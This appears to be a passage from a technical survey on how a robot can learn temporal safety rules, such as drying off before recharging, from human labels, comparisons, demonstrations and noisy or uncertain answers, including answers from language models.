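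This would be a bad way to find out about *wr*, because somebody would have to drive the wet robot onto the charger. The method also records a "no" if the demonstrator can't carry out a sequence. In the building where every route crosses a mat, the robot would record *wr* as unacceptable even if the person didn't mind it. The robot should leave impossible orderings unlabelled, in case it moves to a building where they are possible.

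### Asking whether the history matters

The robot can also ask whether the person would act differently if something different had happened before. Shehab and colleagues (2026) use such queries to learn reward machines from raw positions. The learner chooses two routes that end in the same cell and checks whether the expert behaves differently after each. If so, the routes must lead to different states of the reward machine. If not, the learner can't conclude anything, because the expert may behave the same way in different states. The learner prioritises pairs of routes that lead to the same state in about half of a sample of candidate machines and to different states in the rest.

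Our robot could ask about two ways of reaching the junction, one dry and one through the water. The person would send the robot straight to the charger if it was dry and to the mat if it was wet. This answer would eliminate all eight two-state machines, because each of them merges "start" with "wet". The person wouldn't have to judge a whole run, and the robot wouldn't have to be recharged while wet.

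In the experiments, though, the learner looked up the answers to its queries in the expert's "history policy" instead of asking a person. This policy gives the probability of each action after any sequence of positions. Shehab and colleagues assume that it is available, and say that in practice a learner would have to estimate it from recorded behaviour.

In a pick-up and drop-off task, more than 150,000 candidates fitted the behaviour after histories of up to three steps. The learner kept 10,000 of them and then examined longer histories. When it chose its queries using a sample of 100 candidates, it found the right machine in all 15 trials by 12 steps, while a learner that chose pairs at random had made no useful progress even at 20. But the first learner could check 250 pairs for each additional step, or up to 2,250 in all, which is far too many for a person, so the results are more relevant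 to computation than to questioning people. On a patrol task, the method stored about 0.3 million pairs known to lead to different states, compared with 414 million for an exhaustive search, and took half as long.

### What a comparison rules out

In a comparison, or preference query, the agent shows the person two runs and asks which is better. Ameesh Shah and colleagues combined comparisons with labels to learn automata. Their teacher can prefer either run, call them equally good, or say that they can't be compared. Shah and colleagues assume only that the teacher never prefers an unacceptable run to an acceptable one. If the teacher calls two runs equally good, both must therefore be acceptable or both unacceptable.

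This has an awkward consequence for the robot, which already knows that *wdr* is acceptable and *w* is not:

| Comparison | Person's answer | What the robot learns about *wr* |
|---|---|---|
| *wr* or *wdr*? | *wdr* is better | nothing |
| *wr* or *wdr*? | equally good, or *wr* is better | acceptable |
| *wr* or *w*? | *wr* is better | nothing |
| *wr* or *w*? | equally good, or *w* is better | unacceptable |

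The robot can't learn that *wr* is unacceptable from the natural question of whether the person would rather have *wr* or *wdr*. Somebody who objects to *wr* will choose *wdr*, but so may somebody who accepts both. The robot has to compare *wr* with something it knows is unacceptable, for example by asking, "Would you rather I recharged while wet or stayed wet and didn't recharge?"

Comparisons between two unlabelled traces usually rule out less than labels do. Suppose the person prefers *dr* to *wr*. This eliminates only the 108 of the 1,751 rules that accept *wr* and reject *dr*, leaving 1,643. Labelling both traces would leave 216.

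### Trading labels for comparisons

Ameesh Shah and colleagues set the total cost of the questions at

a × (number of labels) + b × (number of comparisons).

Before each question, their learner finds one promising label query and one promising comparison. It scores each by multiplying the query's cost by the fraction of candidates that would remain after the answer. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which option works better, then chooses between them. It combines two recommendations, one based on the worst-case answer and the other on how useful each type of query has been so far. If the teacher keeps saying that runs can't be compared, the learner shifts towards labels.

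The mixed learner was tested on the rule about drying off before recharging. A program acted as the teacher, answering equivalence queries as well as comparisons. Its comparison answers came from a randomly generated order of preference, which left about one comparison in ten without an answer. With the cost of a comparison fixed at 1, the learner asked for fewer labels as their cost rose. Each time the cost of a label doubled, the learner needed an average of 2.03 more comparisons for each label it saved. Standard L\* needed 11 labels and two equivalence queries for the same task. When a label cost four times as much as a comparison, the mixed learner could use fewer labels than L\*, but it asked more questions overall.

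The exchange rate was much worse on some other tasks. Ameesh Shah and colleagues also report results for the Tomita languages, seven small automata that researchers often use as a benchmark. The table shows results for three of them, with a label costing 8 and a comparison costing 1. The total costs are calculated from the published averages and exclude equivalence queries, which both learners made in equal numbers.

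| Tomita language | Labels, without comparisons | Labels, with comparisons | Comparisons | Total cost without comparisons | Total cost with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

Comparisons halved the total cost for language 5 but raised it for the other two languages, even though a label cost eight times as much as a comparison. One of those two, language 4, accepts any sequence with no more than two zeros in a row. Many safety rules also forbid one pattern and allow everything else, so comparisons may raise the cost of learning them too. An agent should probably track the total cost and stop asking for comparisons if they aren't saving enough labels.

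### Learning mainly from comparisons

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces the labels in L\* with comparisons. Its algorithm, REMAP, fills the L\* table with unknown values. Each comparison shows that two values are equal or that one is higher. When the table contains enough information to build a machine, a constraint solver chooses values that fit the comparisons, and REMAP proposes the resulting machine to the teacher. If the machine is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample and its correct value.

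If the teacher answers consistently and can check whole machines, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine. For a machine with n states and k possible outputs, it proposes at most n + k − 1 machines, or four for the person's rule. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

Hsiung and colleagues make a stronger assumption about preferences than Ameesh Shah and colleagues do. In REMAP, if a person prefers one trace to another, the preferred trace always has the higher value. If the only values are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", a person who prefers *wdr* to *wr* shows that *wr* is unacceptable. But then the person can't prefer one acceptable run to another. If they preferred *r* to *wdr* because the robot stayed dry, REMAP would treat *wdr* as unacceptable. A scale with more levels, such as safe, risky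 and dangerous, would allow some of these preferences.

REMAP was tested on 14 tasks in a simulated office and a simplified version of Minecraft, with a program as the teacher. It learned the correct machine whenever the teacher could check proposals exactly. If its table contained N different traces, it needed about 0.21 N ln N comparisons, while L\* would need N labels. For 1,000 traces, that is about 1,460 comparisons.

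REMAP can also work with a teacher who checks each proposal on random traces, and its result was more likely to be correct when the teacher tested more traces. But this requires labels again, because a person acting as the teacher would have to judge every trace tested. For an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the guarantee requires 74 tests for the first proposal and 116 for the fourth, or 380 across all four.

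*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a learner for the preferences themselves. Its automaton could represent that somebody prefers *wdr* to *wr* without classifying *wr* as acceptable or unacceptable. The learner uses a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't yet select which ones to request.

### Choosing between them

If the robot has already found *wr* and the person can judge it from a description, it should ask for a label. A label is also the best choice for orderings that can't happen in the current building or are too dangerous to perform. In these cases, giving a label takes the person little more effort than making a comparison, and any truthful answer resolves the disagreement about the ordering.

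A demonstration is worth requesting if the robot doesn't know which conditions matter, or if the person finds it easier to do the task than to explain it. The robot should choose a starting point where the person has to make a choice, such as the junction, and record the route as well as the events. It should then ask for a label to confirm anything important. More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. In table-setting work by Ankit Shah and colleagues, repetition made the learner more confident in formulas with too many requirements.

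Demonstrations also take more effort. In its simulations, *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) counts a comparison as 20 units of effort and a demonstration as 50, 100 or 200, depending on the teacher. These figures are assumed, but they follow earlier studies that found demonstrations take more effort than comparisons. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, add that asking for another demonstration burdens someone who has already struggled to show what they wanted. In a comparison, that person only has to pick the run they prefer.

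Comparisons suit tasks where demonstrating is difficult and people can rank runs more easily than they can say at what point a run stops being acceptable. Merker and colleagues use them to follow up on imperfect demonstrations. Their robot first works out which aspects of the task the demonstrator handled carefully and which they neglected. It keeps only what it learned about the carefully handled aspects, then chooses comparisons that differ in the neglected ones. It also tells the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, starting from what the robot kept did up to 30.8% better than standard preference learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both this starting point and the explanations improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together.

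Their robot learns numerical weights for features such as its distance from a person, so the method would need adapting to automata. But our robot could also explain what it is unsure about. Before asking whether the person would prefer it to recharge while wet or stay uncharged, it could say, "I'm not sure whether it matters that I'm wet." Without that explanation, the person might compare the runs by how long they take.

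## What if the person is unsure or wrong?

A wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. If the person mistakenly tells the robot that *wr* (recharging straight after getting wet) is acceptable, the robot permanently discards the right rule and starts recharging while wet. If the person says they aren't sure, the robot can leave *wr* unlabelled and keep avoiding it. Some mistakes can be detected because they conflict with other answers, but such a conflict never occurs if the robot asks only about orderings on which its candidate machines disagree.

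### What one wrong label does

Of the 1,751 consistent rules with at most three states, 486 reject *wr*, and the person's rule is one of them. A mistaken "yes" eliminates all 486. The robot never restores a rule it has eliminated, so it can only choose among the 1,265 remaining wrong rules, even if every later answer is truthful.

The conservative machine doesn't protect against the mistaken "yes", because it accepts every trace the person has labelled acceptable. It therefore accepts *wr*, just as the minimal machines do. The *wr* route takes four steps instead of seven, so the robot chooses it and recharges while wet on every trip. Before asking, the robot estimated a 72% chance that *wr* was acceptable, which was too low to act on, so not asking would have been safer.

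A mistaken "no" usually does less harm, but even one can distort what the robot learns about other orderings. Suppose the person correctly rejects *wr* and *d* but also rejects *dr*, perhaps because they misheard. In the only three-state machines that fit these labels, crossing the drying mat makes a dry robot count as wet and a wet robot count as dry. The robot would then accept *ddr* but refuse *dr* and *wddr*.

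The more answers the robot relies on, the more likely it is that one of them is wrong. Nine answers were enough to determine the person's rule exactly. If each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 61%. Even at 1%, the chance is about 9%.

### Letting the answer be "unsure"

If the robot accepts only yes or no, a person who doesn't know has to guess, and the robot adds the guess to the sample as if the person had known the answer. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested the effect of allowing a third answer, using a language model in place of a person. Elmaaroufi, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues presented a later version, *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language*, at a 2025 workshop of the ICLR machine learning conference.

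In early trials, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure but then gave a definite answer. The system therefore required each reply to end in "yes", "no" or "unsure". It also stored the answers so the model couldn't contradict an earlier reply or a label the learner already had.

The task was the original grid world with lava, and the learner had two demonstrations, which it analysed with DISS, the method that guesses labels from detours. In each round of DISS, it could also put up to 32 questions to the model. The experiment varied four things:

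- how many questions the learner could ask
- whether the prompt stated the drying rule or listed it as unknown
- whether the model could answer "unsure"
- whether the learner used L\* or guess_dfa_VL, which asks about traces that distinguish two small machines.

Without questions, the learner never found a machine that scored as well as the true one on DISS's measure of size and surprise. More questions led to better scores, and many runs found exactly the right machine. Even when the prompt stated all the rules, the learner still needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations. Leaving out the drying rule made little difference to guess_dfa_VL but a large difference to L\*.

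Allowing "unsure" answers improved the results, especially for L\*, and guess_dfa_VL did as well as L\* or better throughout. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute both findings to L\*'s queries, which determine where each transition leads even when the answer wouldn't rule out any of the small machines still under consideration. A wrong answer to such a query doesn't help the learner and can force it to add states that the task doesn't need.

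The comparison was slightly unfair to L\*, which cannot handle "unsure". The experiment recorded those replies as "no" for L\*, while guess_dfa_VL ignored them. L\* still did better with "unsure" than without it, probably because most sequences in a world with lava are unacceptable, so "no" was a better guess than the model's own guess. The experiment also tested only one task in one grid, and a good score doesn't guarantee that the machine matches the intended rule everywhere.

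Our robot shouldn't record "unsure" as "no". If the person hesitated over *dr* and the robot recorded "no", it would conclude that the mat works like a switch. Ignoring the reply is better, but guess_dfa_VL still counts it against the budget, and nothing stops the program from drawing the same trace again. The robot should note that it has asked about *wr*, refuse that trace for now, and find out what the answer depends on. If the person says, "It depends on whether the cover is on the charger," the robot has learned that it lacks a name for an event that matters.

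### When a language model answers for the person

The L\*LM experiments used Mixtral-8x7B, which has long been superseded. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, measured how often a later model, GPT-4o, gave wrong answers. They tested it on automata with 2 to 50 states and short English descriptions. They compared L\* with their own learner, CAPAL, which tolerates some wrong answers. Both learners received a correct counterexample whenever they proposed a wrong machine.

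| How the model answered | Wrong answers | Learned exactly by L\* | Learned exactly by CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| directly | 15.6% | 7% | 25% |
| after step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 57% |
| after reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 68% |
| after reasoning, with contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 82% |
| by writing a program that answers every question | 1.3% | 68% | 93% |

Even when only 1.3% of the answers were wrong, L\* failed on about a third of the automata.

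The last row is surprising, because Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues decided against asking for a program. They worried that arbitrary code would be unsafe to run and might crash or never finish, and that the model would invent the parts of the task nobody had described. Code from better models probably crashes less often. The worry about invented rules remains, because a program written from a description that doesn't mention drying off will still return the same verdict on *wr* every time.

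GPT-4o is no longer current either, and today's models should make fewer reasoning mistakes. Some of Mixtral's were crude. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues print an exchange in which Mixtral approves a sequence after checking only that the robot recharges at some point. Its answer happens to be right, but with the same shortcut it would wrongly approve *wr*.

Even a more capable model can't know a preference that nobody has stated. It can fall back on common knowledge, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call a double-edged sword for tasks with unusual rules. A model would probably object to *wr* without being told, because water can damage a charger. If this charger is waterproof, the objection is wrong and the robot takes an unnecessary detour. Failing to object to a bad ordering is more worrying, because common knowledge doesn't include a rule that exists only in this building.

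On the other hand, a model can answer thousands of questions, which would annoy a person. It would be sensible to use the model for questions like *dr*, where a mistake does little harm, and have a person confirm any "yes" that could lead to damage.

### Teachers who can answer only some questions

A person who can't judge *wr* may still know how it relates to other orderings. They might say, "I don't know if you can recharge while wet, but getting wet twice is no worse than getting wet once." *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) presents a learner that can use this kind of answer. Its teacher can say yes, no or "don't know", and can add facts of the form "if this trace is accepted, so is that one".

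The learner keeps a table like that of L\*, with blanks for the traces the teacher couldn't judge. It turns each if-then fact into a constraint and uses a satisfiability solver to fill in the blanks so that the table describes a machine. If the solver finds no way to do this, the learner adds rows and tries again.

In six of the traces with at most three events, the robot recharges only while wet. If the person says that these are either all acceptable or all unacceptable, one later answer from somebody who knows the charger will settle all six. A comparison can also link the answers for different traces. If people never prefer an unacceptable run to an acceptable one, a person's preference for *wwr* over *wr* implies that *wwr* is acceptable if *wr* is.

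On a benchmark that used "don't know" answers but no if-then facts, the new learner solved 98% of the problems in an average of 6 seconds. An earlier tool, by Moeller and colleagues, solved 96% in an average of 24 seconds. Programs acted as the teachers in these tests.

Those programs return "don't know" when several machines would all be acceptable but give different verdicts on a trace, so the solver may fill in either verdict. For *wr*, however, only one verdict is right. The robot can use the filled-in table to build a hypothesis, but it should keep *wr* marked as undecided when it acts.

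### Finding contradictory answers

Wrong answers sometimes conflict with right ones. When no machine fits all the labels, a satisfiability solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that can't all hold at once. Ameesh Shah and colleagues use the core to decide which answers to drop. They suggest the learner could also alert the user, who could then correct the mistake. In their test on one of the Tomita languages, the learner needed more questions as the error rate rose, because it had to replace the answers it discarded.

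Suppose the person has mistakenly accepted *wr*, and the robot also has correct labels for *rr* (acceptable) and *wwr* (unacceptable). No machine with three states fits. To see why, consider where *w* leads from the start:

- If it leads back to the start, *wwr* ends in the same state as *r*, so the machine accepts it.
- If it leads to a separate "wet" state, that state and the start both reject, which leaves room for only one accepting state. A recharge leads there from the start (because of *r*), from "wet" (because of *wr*) and from the accepting state itself (because of *rr*). The machine therefore accepts anything that ends in a recharge, including *wwr*.

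The core contains six of the robot's eight labels, those for ε, *w*, *r*, *wr*, *rr* and *wwr*. Dropping any one of them would let some three-state machine fit, so the core doesn't show which label is wrong. If the robot dropped the label for *wwr*, it would keep the wrong label and go on recharging while wet. The robot should show the person the conflict instead. Someone who sees that they allowed *wr* but forbade *wwr* will probably notice the mistake.

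Normally, though, the robot would never reach this point. After the answers to *wr* and *rr*, all the remaining three-state machines accept *wwr*, so the robot has no reason to ask about it. When the robot asks about an ordering on which two candidates disagree, one of them always fits the answer. With a fixed limit on the number of states, such questions can never leave the robot without a consistent machine, even if every answer is wrong. They worked well for L\*LM, but they can't catch mistakes.

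A contradiction can arise only if the person volunteers a label or the robot asks a question whose answer it already predicts. Ameesh Shah and colleagues suggest ending with a round of these redundant questions. For our robot, the best ones would be about orderings similar to any whose "yes" label could lead to damage. One question about *wwr* would expose the mistake about *wr*.

Two kinds of error would still go unnoticed. First, if the robot may add states freely, it can explain the conflict by learning a four-state rule under which it may recharge after getting wet once but not twice. Without a limit on the number of states, answers contradict each other only if the same trace is given both labels. Second, if the person wrongly believes that the charger is waterproof, they will accept *wr*, *wwr* and *dwr*, and those answers fit the two-state machine.

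### Asking again

The robot can avoid discarding the right rule by keeping a probability for each rule instead of eliminating any. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, a "yes" to *wr* multiplies the probability of each rule that accepts *wr* by 0.9 and that of each rule that rejects it by 0.1. The robot then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Starting with the 1,751 rules equally probable, it gets these results for *wr*:

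| Answers so far | Chance that *wr* is acceptable | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| one "yes" | 96% | ask again |
| two "yes" | 99.5% | act |
| one "no" | 22% | refuse |

The recommendations use the earlier costs of 100 for a wrong recharge, 5 for an unnecessary refusal and 1 for a question. After a "no", the robot has no reason to ask again, because it would refuse whatever the second answer was. After a "yes", a second question is well worth asking. Asking once and acting on the answer has an expected cost of 4.1, which is higher than the 3.6 for refusing without asking. If the robot asks again after a "yes" and refuses when the answers conflict, the expected cost falls to 2.6.

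This assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. Chen and colleagues show that this is often untrue of language models. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, asking 30 times about each number. For several numbers, it was wrong more than half the time. Repeating such a question and taking a majority vote makes the final answer more likely to be wrong. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) similarly reports that a version of L\* that tests its hypotheses on random traces coped well with random errors but poorly with errors that followed a pattern.

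People make both kinds of error. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) distinguish mistakes, which can have any cause, from misconceptions, where someone has the wrong idea about a subject. If the person misheard the question, asking again will probably help. But if they think the charger is waterproof, they will say yes every time, and the robot's 99.5% will mean nothing. Asking somebody else, or asking the person why, would be a better check.

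CAPAL handles persistent errors by asking many different questions instead of repeating one. To decide whether two states are the same, it takes a trace that leads to each state, adds the same set of endings to both traces, and counts how often the verdicts differ. If each answer is wrong with probability η, two identical states will appear to differ on about 2η(1 − η) of the endings, or 18% when η is 0.1. CAPAL treats the states as different if the share is clearly higher than that.

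For the robot, the correct answers for "start" and "wet" differ on four endings (*r*, *rw*, *rd* and *rr*) of the 13 with at most two events. With 10% errors, the answers are expected to differ on about 38% of the endings, so the test could work. But comparing this one pair of states would take 17 new questions, which is reasonable for a language model but far too many for a person.

CAPAL also needs correct counterexamples to repair any mistakes that remain. *CEDAR* (2026) describes a system that uses CAPAL with a language model. To find counterexamples, the system carries out a shortest path to acceptance in its current machine and learns from any failure. Our robot would therefore have to perform *wr* to test its permissive machine, and it would miss any damage that appeared later.

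### How well people judge orderings

Ameesh Shah and colleagues say people are relatively bad at membership queries and more reliable when comparing two runs. They cite three studies. Judging by their titles, one is about learning reward functions, and the other two compare relative judgements with rating scales, one in developmental research and one in medical imaging. A rating scale requires finer distinctions than a yes-or-no answer about *wr*, so these studies are weak evidence about event orderings.

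Greenman and colleagues tested people's understanding of linear temporal logic in four rounds, with 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas. From the second round on, they also judged whether a short trace satisfied a formula. They made errors on all three tasks, most often when writing formulas, and the researchers' errors were similar to the students'.

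The person with the robot has an easier job because they don't have to read any notation and only have to say whether they would be happy with what the robot did. They could still misjudge a long trace by losing track of whether the robot was wet at the end, but the study doesn't show how often that would happen.

Checking a whole rule seems to be much harder. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a grid-world game of capture the flag. The participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the constraints, which made them more accurate on valid sets and less accurate on invalid ones. This supports Angluin's doubts about asking people equivalence queries.

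If people have the same tendency when they judge single orderings, which these studies did not test, wrong "yes" answers will be more common than wrong "no" answers. The robot could guard against this by wording its question so that a mistaken "yes" is safe. For example, it could ask "Should I dry off before I recharge?", where a careless "yes" adds three steps, instead of "May I recharge now?", where a careless "yes" could damage the charger.

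It may also help if the robot says what it is unsure about. In a user study by Merker and colleagues, 12 participants compared simulated runs of a robot arm carrying coffee. They answered ten questions per task, with and without a one-sentence explanation naming the feature the robot needed to learn about, such as its distance from a laptop. With the explanations, the robot learned more, and participants found the questions easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. But they didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't clearly prefer the explanations.

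That study concerned feature weights, not event orderings, and the experimenters told the robot which feature to mention. In simulation, when only one feature needed attention, the explanations helped at first, but results got worse as the questions continued. The simulated person considered only the named feature, so the robot stopped learning how to balance it against the others.

Our robot doesn't know in advance that being wet matters, so it can't point that out. But it can present *wr* alongside orderings the person has already approved: "I know I can recharge straight away, and I know I can recharge after getting wet and drying off. Can I also recharge without drying off?" The contrast draws attention to the missing step without suggesting an answer.
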